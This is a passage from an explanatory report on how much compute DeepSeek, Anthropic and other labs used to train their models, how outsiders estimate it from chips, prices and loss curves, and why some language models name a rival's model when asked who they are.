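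The largest numbers in the debate refer to hardware. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They thought it had around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that operating them cost $944 million.

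The public can't retrace these estimates, because they rest on the firm's own analysis and Patel and colleagues refer readers to its Accelerator Model, a data product, for details. The $1.6 billion is probably not separate evidence, because it works out to $32,000 per chip, close to the market price of an H100. An error in the chip count would therefore make the cost wrong too. Interconnects reports that other estimates at the time were as low as 20,000 chips, counted in equivalents of the older A100.

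Sources also disagree about which chips DeepSeek has. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the United States had banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek used H800s, which it had acquired lawfully. That September, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s. Zhao and colleagues write that "just over two thousand GPUs" were connected to the network they describe, but that figure is for one cluster and not the company's total.

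The hardware estimates don't contradict the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, V3's pre-training occupied about 4% of them for eight weeks. The company shares its chips with High-Flyer, and the two firms also use them for trading, research and serving customers. Patel and colleagues object to treating $6 million as the whole cost of the model. They compare this to mistaking one line of a parts list for the price of the product. They don't argue that the final run took longer than DeepSeek reported.

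### What does R1's $294,000 cover?

In the same article, Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no compute figure. They wrote that DeepSeek omitted it deliberately, because it would show that the company had more chips than its public story suggested. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000, on a cluster of 512 H800s, with the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*.

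*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks this down into 147,000 GPU-hours, again at $2 each:

- R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 hours.
- Creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 hours.
- Training R1 itself took 41,000 hours.

The run times match the reported GPU-hours. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, each on 512 chips, which works out to about 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours.

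The $294,000 figure excludes the base model because both versions of R1 started from V3's finished pre-training, which DeepSeek had already counted in V3's cost. The figure is therefore the cost of turning an existing base model into R1. Training R1 from scratch would also require training the base model, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. The figure also leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on its A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, and the wages of the people who edited and checked training examples.

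Press coverage often failed to separate the cost of training the base model, V3, from the added cost of turning it into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says under its headline that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, although the article itself adds the roughly $6 million for the base model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* mistakenly gives roughly $6 million as the reported training cost of R1.

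R1 is also a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with a later disclosure. In early 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of R1's additional training at about $1 million, 3.4 times the figure DeepSeek later disclosed. Its estimate of the underlying compute was much further off. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers R1-Zero wrote at each training step. It used 65,536, a number from an earlier DeepSeek project, but the *Nature* version of the R1 paper gives 512. Epoch AI had warned that this guess was its largest source of uncertainty.

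The new settings imply an upper limit on the compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with a maximum answer length of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the maximum, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion that Epoch AI assumed. At $8N$ per token, that is about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, not counting the extra attention compute for long answers. On these settings, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training, far below Epoch AI's estimate of a fifth.

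The cost estimate was closer because a second error partly offset the first. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips as efficiently as pre-training. By the same count, R1-Zero's utilization was at most 17% of the 16-bit peak, and probably far lower, since most answers were much shorter than the maximum. Such low utilization isn't suspicious, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which uses chips poorly, and the slowest answers can hold up the rest. GPU-hours are therefore a poor guide to the compute of a reinforcement learning run.

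DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero's training data don't match. With 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. The list may describe a different version of the dataset. The mismatch doesn't affect the GPU-hours, and it remained in the paper after peer review at *Nature*.

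### The US agencies' objection

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation" (quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

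The agencies question what the cost figure should include, but they don't dispute the GPU-hours. As SecureWorld points out, they cite DeepSeek's own report and offer no independent accounting of the cost. How strong their argument is depends on what "true cost" means.

If the missing cost is the price of the answers, it is probably small. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was very expensive in early 2025, at $60 per million output tokens. At that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $600,000, and about 93 billion would cost as much as V3's reported training. The agencies refer to billions of tokens in total, across six companies and almost two years. They also describe resellers who offered access at a fraction of the official price.

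The advisory lists Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek targeted. All four came out in 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 and published the $5.6 million figure. Of the models that SecureWorld names, only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have contributed to that version of V3.

The agencies may instead mean what it cost American labs to develop the teacher models. That is a far larger sum, but there is no agreed way to divide it among everyone who later trains on a model's answers. DeepSeek's total excludes the cost of all training data, most of which was web pages and books. GPU-hour figures from other labs, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, don't include the cost of data either.

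DeepSeek's total also leaves out the training of its own teacher model. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours listed for that stage are far too few to include training the teacher. The published R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, not counting the training of its base model. If the earlier version used for V3 took about as many, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%.

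The objection is strongest against the conclusion many people drew from the figure, that any competent team could match the leading labs for about $6 million. If V3 is good partly because it was trained on answers from a rival's model, a team without access to such a model would have to spend more to get the same result. DeepSeek denies deliberately using rivals' outputs, and the GPU-hours can't show whether V3 benefited from them.

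## How good are outside estimates when a lab publishes no figures?

DeepSeek published parameters, tokens and GPU-hours, so outsiders could check each figure against the others. Anthropic and OpenAI publish none of these for their leading models. Outsiders have to infer those models' compute from test scores, from the price and speed of the service, or from what is known of the company's chips, buildings and spending. They rarely find out how close their estimates were. Anthropic gave them a partial answer in December 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high.

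### Chips, buildings and money

A lab can't use more computation than its chips can perform, so a chip count sets a ceiling on any training run. Epoch AI, in posts collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, lists the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, among a quick succession of record-holders for computing capacity at a single site. Early accounts put 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips there, each with a 16-bit peak of about 650 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, a run of 100 days could use:

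$$(4 \times 10^{5}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 9.0 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The same chips could finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 11 days. The building looks the same from outside in either case, and most of its chips may be serving customers' requests or running experiments. The ceiling can also be too low, because a lab can split one run across several sites.

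Outside analysts often infer even the number of chips from electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 32 Trainium 2 chips need 24–27 kilowatts, and that seven buildings at New Carlisle could draw 65 megawatts each. That is enough power for 540,000 to 610,000 chips, about one and a half times the number in the early accounts. Purchases are no easier to interpret, because cloud companies buy many of the chips that labs use. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware ran as high as about 50,000 chips, while V3 trained on 2,048.

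Spending gives a tighter limit when someone ties it to a particular model. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in his newsletter that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of a new generation of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anthropic contacted him to say that the model did not belong in that class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he corrected the post. That cost is consistent with the lower compute class, since \$20–50 million buys between $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at \$2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Reaching $10^{26}$ would cost about \$140 million under the same assumptions. But Anthropic gave no exact cost and did not say what the cost covered, and the company may have paid much more or less than \$2 an hour.

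Executives' remarks are usually vaguer than that. In June 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training a model at about \$100 million. The same conversion gives $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but observers had to guess which model he meant. Such a remark helps narrow an estimate only if the speaker names the model and says whether the cost includes experiments and salaries.

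### What price and speed show about a model's size

A company that serves a model pays for chip time on every token, and a model with more active parameters needs more of it. This lets an observer work backwards from the price. If serving one token costs $c$ dollars, a chip costs $h$ dollars per second and has peak speed $P$, and the service runs at utilization $u$, then the $2N$ operations needed for each token imply:

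$$N \approx \frac{c \, P \, u}{2h}$$

To get from the published price to the cost of serving, the observer has to subtract a profit margin, which is usually a guess or a leaked figure. The utilization is also a guess. If serving costs \$1 per million tokens on H100s rented at \$2 an hour, the formula gives 580 billion active parameters at 65% utilization and 270 billion at 30%. The model will seem smaller than it is if the lab sells below cost, and larger if the lab has a high margin.

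The speed at which a model writes puts a rough upper limit on its number of active parameters, because the chips must read at least those parameters from memory to write a token. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so a model that writes 60 tokens a second for one user on them can have at most about 450 billion active parameters, at one byte each. But outsiders rarely know how many chips share the work. Many services also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass, so the large model can have more active parameters than this calculation allows.

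Neither method reveals the number of training tokens, which affects the $6ND$ estimate as much as model size does. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter, Kimi K2 on 484, and the small Qwen3-8B on more than 4,000. Even an observer who knew a model's exact size could be wrong about its compute by a factor of ten.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

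Anthropic made the disclosure on 4 December, in Kaplan's article and in posts on X by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. It covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic added that many of them used considerably less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The disclosure gives an upper limit for most of the models released that year, but it doesn't name them or give a figure for any single model.

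Post-training appears to count towards the limit. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. The detail matters because a limit on pre-training alone would have given little information about the total.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, pointed out how many exceptions the word "most" allows. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below it, and possibly Opus 5. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, but it does say that the majority includes some frontier models, so the majority can't consist only of small ones.

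Anthropic also did not explain how it counts. Three choices could change the totals:

- Labs may build a new model by continuing to train an old one, and Nesov infers from the published loss curves that both Anthropic and OpenAI do so. The count could include the earlier training or begin where the new training begins.
- A model may learn from a larger model in the same company. Nesov suggests, as a possibility, that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5. A count for the student would normally leave out the teacher's training.
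- The count may or may not include the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The figure covers single training runs, not a company's overall use of compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the disclosure, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This would explain how a company can use all of a site like New Carlisle and still release models that took less than two weeks of the site's capacity to train. It also suggests that the old rule of thumb, that a whole project takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, may be too low for a lab like Anthropic.

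### How far off were the estimates?

Nesov's own figures are a useful test, because he published his assumptions and then revised them within a day of the disclosure. He had estimated that Anthropic first trained Opus 4.x with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. He combined a size inferred from prices and margins with a guess at how many tokens per parameter make the best use of a given amount of compute. If $D = rN$, the usual formula becomes:

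$$C \approx 6 r N^2$$

An error in $N$ therefore counts twice. Both versions of the estimate follow from this formula:

| | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute | $3.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
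| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Assumed utilization when serving | 60–70% | about 40% |

Training would take about three months in either version, at 40% utilization. Anthropic's prices, which hadn't changed, fit both. Nesov cut the total fourfold by assuming a less efficient service, a smaller model and fewer tokens, none of which was implausible on its own. The revised figure shows that prices only loosely constrain estimates of compute, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's claim, because he chose the new assumptions to fit that claim.

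If Opus 4.x is among the models below $10^{26}$, the first estimate of $3 \times 10^{26}$ was at least three times too high. Nesov attached no error band to the figure in that discussion. A threefold error is unremarkable by the standards of Epoch AI's database, where a "likely" estimate has a tenfold margin. With that margin, Nesov's estimate would range from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{27}$, and Anthropic's statement would not refute it. But many readers wanted to know which side of $10^{26}$ a model was on, and a range that wide includes both sides.

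Nobody outside the labs can score forecasts for the whole industry either when the labs don't publish their totals. In June 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated trends in investment and in the number of models per year, and projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027. It projected about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It put an 80% confidence interval around each scenario to cover uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and how labs divide their compute among models. Anthropic's disclosure makes the lower end more likely, because it shows that a leading lab has released several strong models that don't exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP.

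### Why the errors tend to be upwards

The benchmark method assumes that the unknown lab gets as much capability from each operation as the labs behind the reference models. Write $e$ for the unknown lab's efficiency and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference models. The estimate is then:

$$C_{\text{est}} = C_{\text{true}} \times \frac{e}{e_{\text{ref}}}$$

If a lab's methods are three times as efficient as the reference labs' methods, a model it trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP will look like one that took $3 \times 10^{26}$. This can happen even when the score is accurate, because the score measures how much compute the reference labs would have needed to reach it.

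Reference models tend to be less efficient than the models they are used to judge, because labs that publish their compute are often behind the leaders and any published model is older than the newest one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) and Han (2026) measured how quickly efficiency changes. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better training recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

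If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under a doubling every year. Reference models two years out of date would then make an estimate about 3.5 times too high. The experiment used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP per model, a ten-millionth of the scale in question, so the exact rate may not hold at that larger scale. It also used only public recipes and data. More of the gain came from data, which is the part of a closed lab's work that outsiders know least about.

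Extra reinforcement learning and a stronger teacher model both push benchmark-based estimates of training compute too high. Estimates could be too low for a lab that wastes compute, because an enormous model trained badly will look like a smaller one trained well. This is less likely for the leading labs, and Anthropic's complaint that estimates run too high is what we would expect given the method's weaknesses.

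### What the loss curves measure

Kaplan's article also contained a chart of pre-training loss for Claude models since 2023, figures that labs had long kept secret. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published a similar curve on 22 November and proposed that labs use such figures to agree on common limits.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is the average:

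$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss $L$ of zero. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is $e^L$. Labs measure loss on the pre-trained model, before reinforcement learning.

These are some of the published values, as 机器之心 read them off Kaplan's charts. The last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks and does reflect post-training.

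| Model | Pre-training loss, on its own lab's scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The values in the middle column can't be meaningfully compared across labs. Doing so would suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, predicts text far better than OpenAI's best released model of November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than most prose.

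The way a lab splits text into tokens also affects the loss per token. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss there is $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its average loss is 1.4, half as much, even though the predictions are equally good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this as a possible problem even within OpenAI's curve, because the company changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test data.

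An outsider also can't convert loss into FLOP. Within one training recipe, loss usually falls with compute along a curve of the form $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the part that no amount of compute removes. The constants depend on the recipe and the test data, and neither lab has published them. Not knowing $E$ is enough to make the estimate unreliable. Loss fell from 0.248 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Assuming $\alpha = 0.07$, roughly the exponent in recent experiments on small models, Fable 5.2 took 1.9 times as much pre-training compute as Fable 5.1 if $E$ is zero, and 5.5 times as much if $E$ is 0.15. If Anthropic improved its data or methods in between, which would change $A$, the extra compute could have been much smaller.

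Improved methods probably affected the Claude curve. Opus 5.5 reached a lower loss than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier, although Opus is the smaller line of models. Nesov attributes this to new techniques worth about as much as tripling the compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharp bend in OpenAI's curve in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the bend and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better methods could each have contributed, and the curve doesn't separate their effects.

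The curves are more useful for comparing models from the same lab. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which fits the common guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's pre-training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, also have the same loss to three decimal places, which is new evidence for Anthropic's 2025 correction. Claude 3.7 scored 10.5 points higher on the capability index, and a benchmark-based estimate would attribute that gain to a bigger training run, but its pre-trained base was apparently no better than Claude 3.5's. The match is not proof, because two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute.

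A lab could also shift its published loss on purpose. Kaplan warns that developers facing a limit could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pre-training. Customers never see the loss, so they would be unlikely to complain.

### Should outsiders believe Anthropic's statement?

Anthropic's correction is a lab's claim about its own training, and the company has several reasons to want it accepted. A low figure makes its engineers look good. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the posts, McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he admits it can't see their data. The figure also supports Anthropic's position on policy. Kaplan and McCandlish want regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research,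 and a strong model trained with modest compute is their best example. A lab may also have a legal reason to report totals below $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold at which some American rules start to apply.

That last motive is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has asked for. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower, and IT之家 quotes McCandlish as saying this could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The disclosure also helps competitors, who can learn from it how little compute they might need to catch up. Anthropic's staff know the real totals, so a plain falsehood would require many people to keep quiet. The statement also agrees with the 2025 correction, made when the company had no such campaign to support.

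The public record is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't verify it, because it would be just as consistent with a claim of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The known capacity at New Carlisle would allow runs well below $10^{26}$ FLOP and runs several times above it, the prices fit totals above and below that figure, and the loss curve has no compute scale. On balance, it is believable that outside estimates run high, since independent evidence about efficiency also suggests this. Only Anthropic can currently say how much too high they were for any particular Claude model.

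## Why do models say they are a rival's model?

Outsiders who suspect that a lab has distilled a rival's model often start by asking the lab's model who it is, and sometimes it gives the rival's name. Users have reported such errors since at least 2023, in models from both Chinese and American companies.

### Four well-known cases

Within days of DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024, users on X noticed that it called itself ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) reports the same result from the outlet's own tests. The model also described itself as a version of GPT-4 from 2023 and gave instructions for OpenAI's programming interface (API) instead of DeepSeek's. According to Neowin, the prompt "What model are you?" produced "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." In eight attempts by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, the model identified itself as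 ChatGPT five times and as DeepSeek-V3 three times. With so few attempts, the rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, often called itself Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes a user who got this answer after asking "who are you?" with no system prompt. A system prompt is the instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. In a survey two months later, Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to just "hi".

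Anthropic's own models have made the same kind of mistake in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as ChatGPT when asked 你叫什么名字 ("What's your name?") and its developer as DeepSeek when asked 你是哪家公司开发的 ("Which company developed you?").

Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026. Within hours, users were posting replies in which it answered 你是什么模型 ("What model are you?") by calling itself Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Alibaba's Qwen. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) collects reports from several forums. The model told some users it was Qwen, told others it was DeepSeek, and gave others its correct name. One user got the correct name just by switching to English. The reports don't include how often the model gave the same answer when asked again.

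### How a model arrives at a name

A model has no record of its own origin. It answers a question about its name as it answers any other, by calculating a probability for each next token and choosing one. The probabilities depend on what it learned in pre-training and post-training and on the text in its context window, including any system prompt. Developers usually add identity training, in which the model is trained on example conversations where the assistant gives the right name and maker.

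The answer can therefore be wrong even when it is fluent and detailed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash once called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its release date as April 2024, but Anthropic released that model in June 2024.

A model chooses each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce several names. The temperature setting, which Hinton and colleagues raised to flatten a teacher's probabilities, controls how random the choice is. Lowering it makes the most likely name even more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives its own name a probability of 80% and a rival's name 20%. At 0.7, the rival's name would appear in about 12% of answers. At zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, it would never appear. Two testers can get different results from the same model because they used different settings, or because one of them asked only once.

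Once a name appears in a conversation, it becomes part of the text that the model continues. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes found that Kimi K2.5 might call itself Kimi, GPT or Claude, but then tended to keep using whichever name came up first.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they have no better access to their origin. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's reasoning on "Who are you?" included "As ChatGPT, I should respond". Reasoning seems to help when a model has already learned the right name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their APIs, and the models gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. The paper found that older models without reasoning did not clearly recognize their identity.

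### The first systematic count

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how common the problem was. The researchers collected 27 models and compiled 77 questions about a model's name, maker, abilities and connections to other companies. Some questions came from the internet, and a language model generated others. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English, and used a language model to classify the answers. They stopped questioning each model after its first confused answer, so the study counts models that failed at least once but doesn't measure how often each one failed.

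Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) failed. In 63% of the errors, the model named the wrong maker. Models almost never gave a wrong answer when asked directly for their name, which Li and colleagues attribute to developers having fixed the best-known mistakes. In 2023, for example, iFlytek's Spark said that OpenAI had developed it and directed a user to OpenAI's developer site. By the time of the study, it answered every identity question with the same correct introduction.

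The paper's text lists five open-source and two proprietary models among the seven, but a table lists three proprietary ones. The study's definition of confusion was also broader than misidentification, and could include a model's vague or inaccurate description of its own purpose.

To find the cause, the researchers compared how often models used each part of speech when answering the same questions. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech $i$, the distance between them is:

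$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

Two versions of OpenAI's older GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. The models that had misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from the models they named, so the researchers concluded that the wrong answers were hallucinations (plausible inventions), not signs of copying.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The comparison could expose a company that had relabeled someone else's model. But a model trained on a rival's answers is still a different model, and its mix of nouns and verbs can differ from the rival's. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, from another Chinese company, looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. And the researchers assumed from the start that developers were acting in good faith.

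### The sweep of 102 models

A larger survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2026. Its author had Claude test 102 models with 32 prompts each through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The prompts included "What is your name?" and "Introduce yourself", Chinese translations of these, greetings, and "Are you…?" with the model's official name.

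The author repeated some prompts, making 56 calls per model and about 5,700 overall, of which 99.2% succeeded. The post says that seven prompts ran four times each and the other 25 ran once, but that would make only 53 calls per model, while eight repeated prompts would give 56. Every call used a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 500 tokens and no system prompt. The author left out another 25 models, including versions of Grok, MiniMax and ByteDance's Seed, because every available provider added hidden system prompts to them.

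A keyword search then looked for the names of other models and developers in the answers and in any visible reasoning. These models had the highest rates. The last column gives the number of calls that each percentage implies.

| Model | Rate of misidentification | Calls out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 77% | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 22 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 27% | 15 |
| Mercury 2 | 23% | 13 |
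| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Mistral models and several Qwen models gave a wrong name only on Chinese prompts. The post gives two totals for the models that misidentified themselves, 36 in its introduction and 38 in its results. The total of 38 fits its statement that the other 64 were consistent.

Because the search covered reasoning as well as answers, a model could count as misidentifying itself even if its final answer was correct. Most tests consisted of a single prompt and answer, so they don't show what happens in longer conversations, but the author continued a few. When told that it was not really Claude, Kimi K2.5 said in one run that it would be sceptical, and in another that it would have to take the suggestion seriously, since it couldn't inspect its own weights.

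### Why the counts differ

The LessWrong post *Who do LLMs self identify as* describes a follow-up with 190 models. It used eight short questions in eight languages, each asked five times, which makes 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, compared with 37% in the March sweep. That doesn't mean the problem had grown. If a model gives a wrong name at rate $r$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent answers is:

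$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 43% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 56 tries and a 96% chance in 320. The median model in the follow-up was wrong in less than 1% of its answers, so the share of models that were wrong at least once depends heavily on how many times each was asked. Each model's error rate is more informative.

ZenMux, which sells access to many developers' models, publishes more recent rates in its *Data Explorer*. In late 2026 it covered 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. Of these answers, 84.5% identified the model correctly and 8.2% named another company. LongCat 2.5 Preview, Tencent's Hy3 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced more than half of the wrong names. Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were correct every time.

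ZenMux's results conflict with the LessWrong surveys on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose Chinese answers were all correct in ZenMux's data. ZenMux may have used different questions or a system prompt that named the model. It doesn't say whether it used system prompts, which makes its results harder to compare with the surveys.

### The best-known assistant

A model can learn to behave like an assistant without learning which assistant it is. If the training examples contain no name, the model will most likely give one that it has often seen used for an AI assistant. A commenter on the March sweep wrote that some models trained on text from before 2022 would claim to be Siri or Alexa.

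ChatGPT then took over that role. According to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, virtually every model trained as an assistant in the period after ChatGPT's launch called itself an OpenAI product. As other assistants became common in training text, the name a model was likely to give depended more on the context, though most wrong names in that survey were still ChatGPT or Claude. A model could learn to associate being an assistant with ChatGPT from news articles, without seeing any text ChatGPT wrote.

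### Text from other models on the web

Contamination gives a model more direct examples to imitate, because people post chatbot conversations online and some include the chatbot introducing itself. iFlytek gave roughly this explanation for Spark's answers in 2023, saying that developers often train on the same public datasets and that its data had included links to OpenAI's site.

Gjorgjievski thinks contamination is the most likely reason for the Opus 4.8 answers. Qwen's outputs, documentation and self-introductions are widespread on the Chinese-language internet, so a short question in Chinese could lead Claude to answer as Qwen. The follow-up survey on LessWrong supports this, since Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when prompted in Chinese.

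In ZenMux's tests, Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly in 67.3% of answers in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but in 99.1% in traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Qwen and DeepSeek both come from mainland companies. The wrong names in this data were mostly DeepSeek, and none was recorded as Qwen, so the model's identity seems to have been weak in simplified Chinese and not firmly tied to one rival.

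The French results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be a similar case. The model failed to identify itself in 18 of 110 French answers. Across all languages, about 18 of its answers named Mistral, a French company. ZenMux doesn't break down the wrong names by language, but the answers naming Mistral are probably the same as the failed French ones.

Moonshot also attributed Kimi K2.5's answers about its identity to its pre-training data. Nuñez reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026) that company staff, answering a question on Reddit, said Moonshot had given extra weight to recent coding data from the internet, which seems to be more closely associated with the word "Claude". They said the model was very likely to answer "Kimi" with the right system prompt, but an empty prompt left it in an "undefined area" that reflected its pre-training data.

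This is plausible, because programmers discuss Claude a great deal. But most of that discussion is about Claude, and it trains a model to call itself Claude less directly than text in which an assistant says it is Claude. Moonshot didn't say how much of the second kind was in its data, and outsiders can't check. The staff also pointed out that K2.5 beats Claude on several benchmarks, but that doesn't show where the name came from, since a model trained on another model's outputs can still beat it on some tests.

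### Identity training in only some languages

Identity training can override these associations with very few examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the training data of Ai2's Tülu 3, in which only 220 of 940,000 prompts were about the model's identity. Those prompts were enough that the model learned Ai2 had made it and sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

The effect may not carry over to every language. These are the shares of correct answers that ZenMux recorded for four models:

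| Model | English | Simplified Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 67.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Tencent Hy3 Preview | 59.1% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
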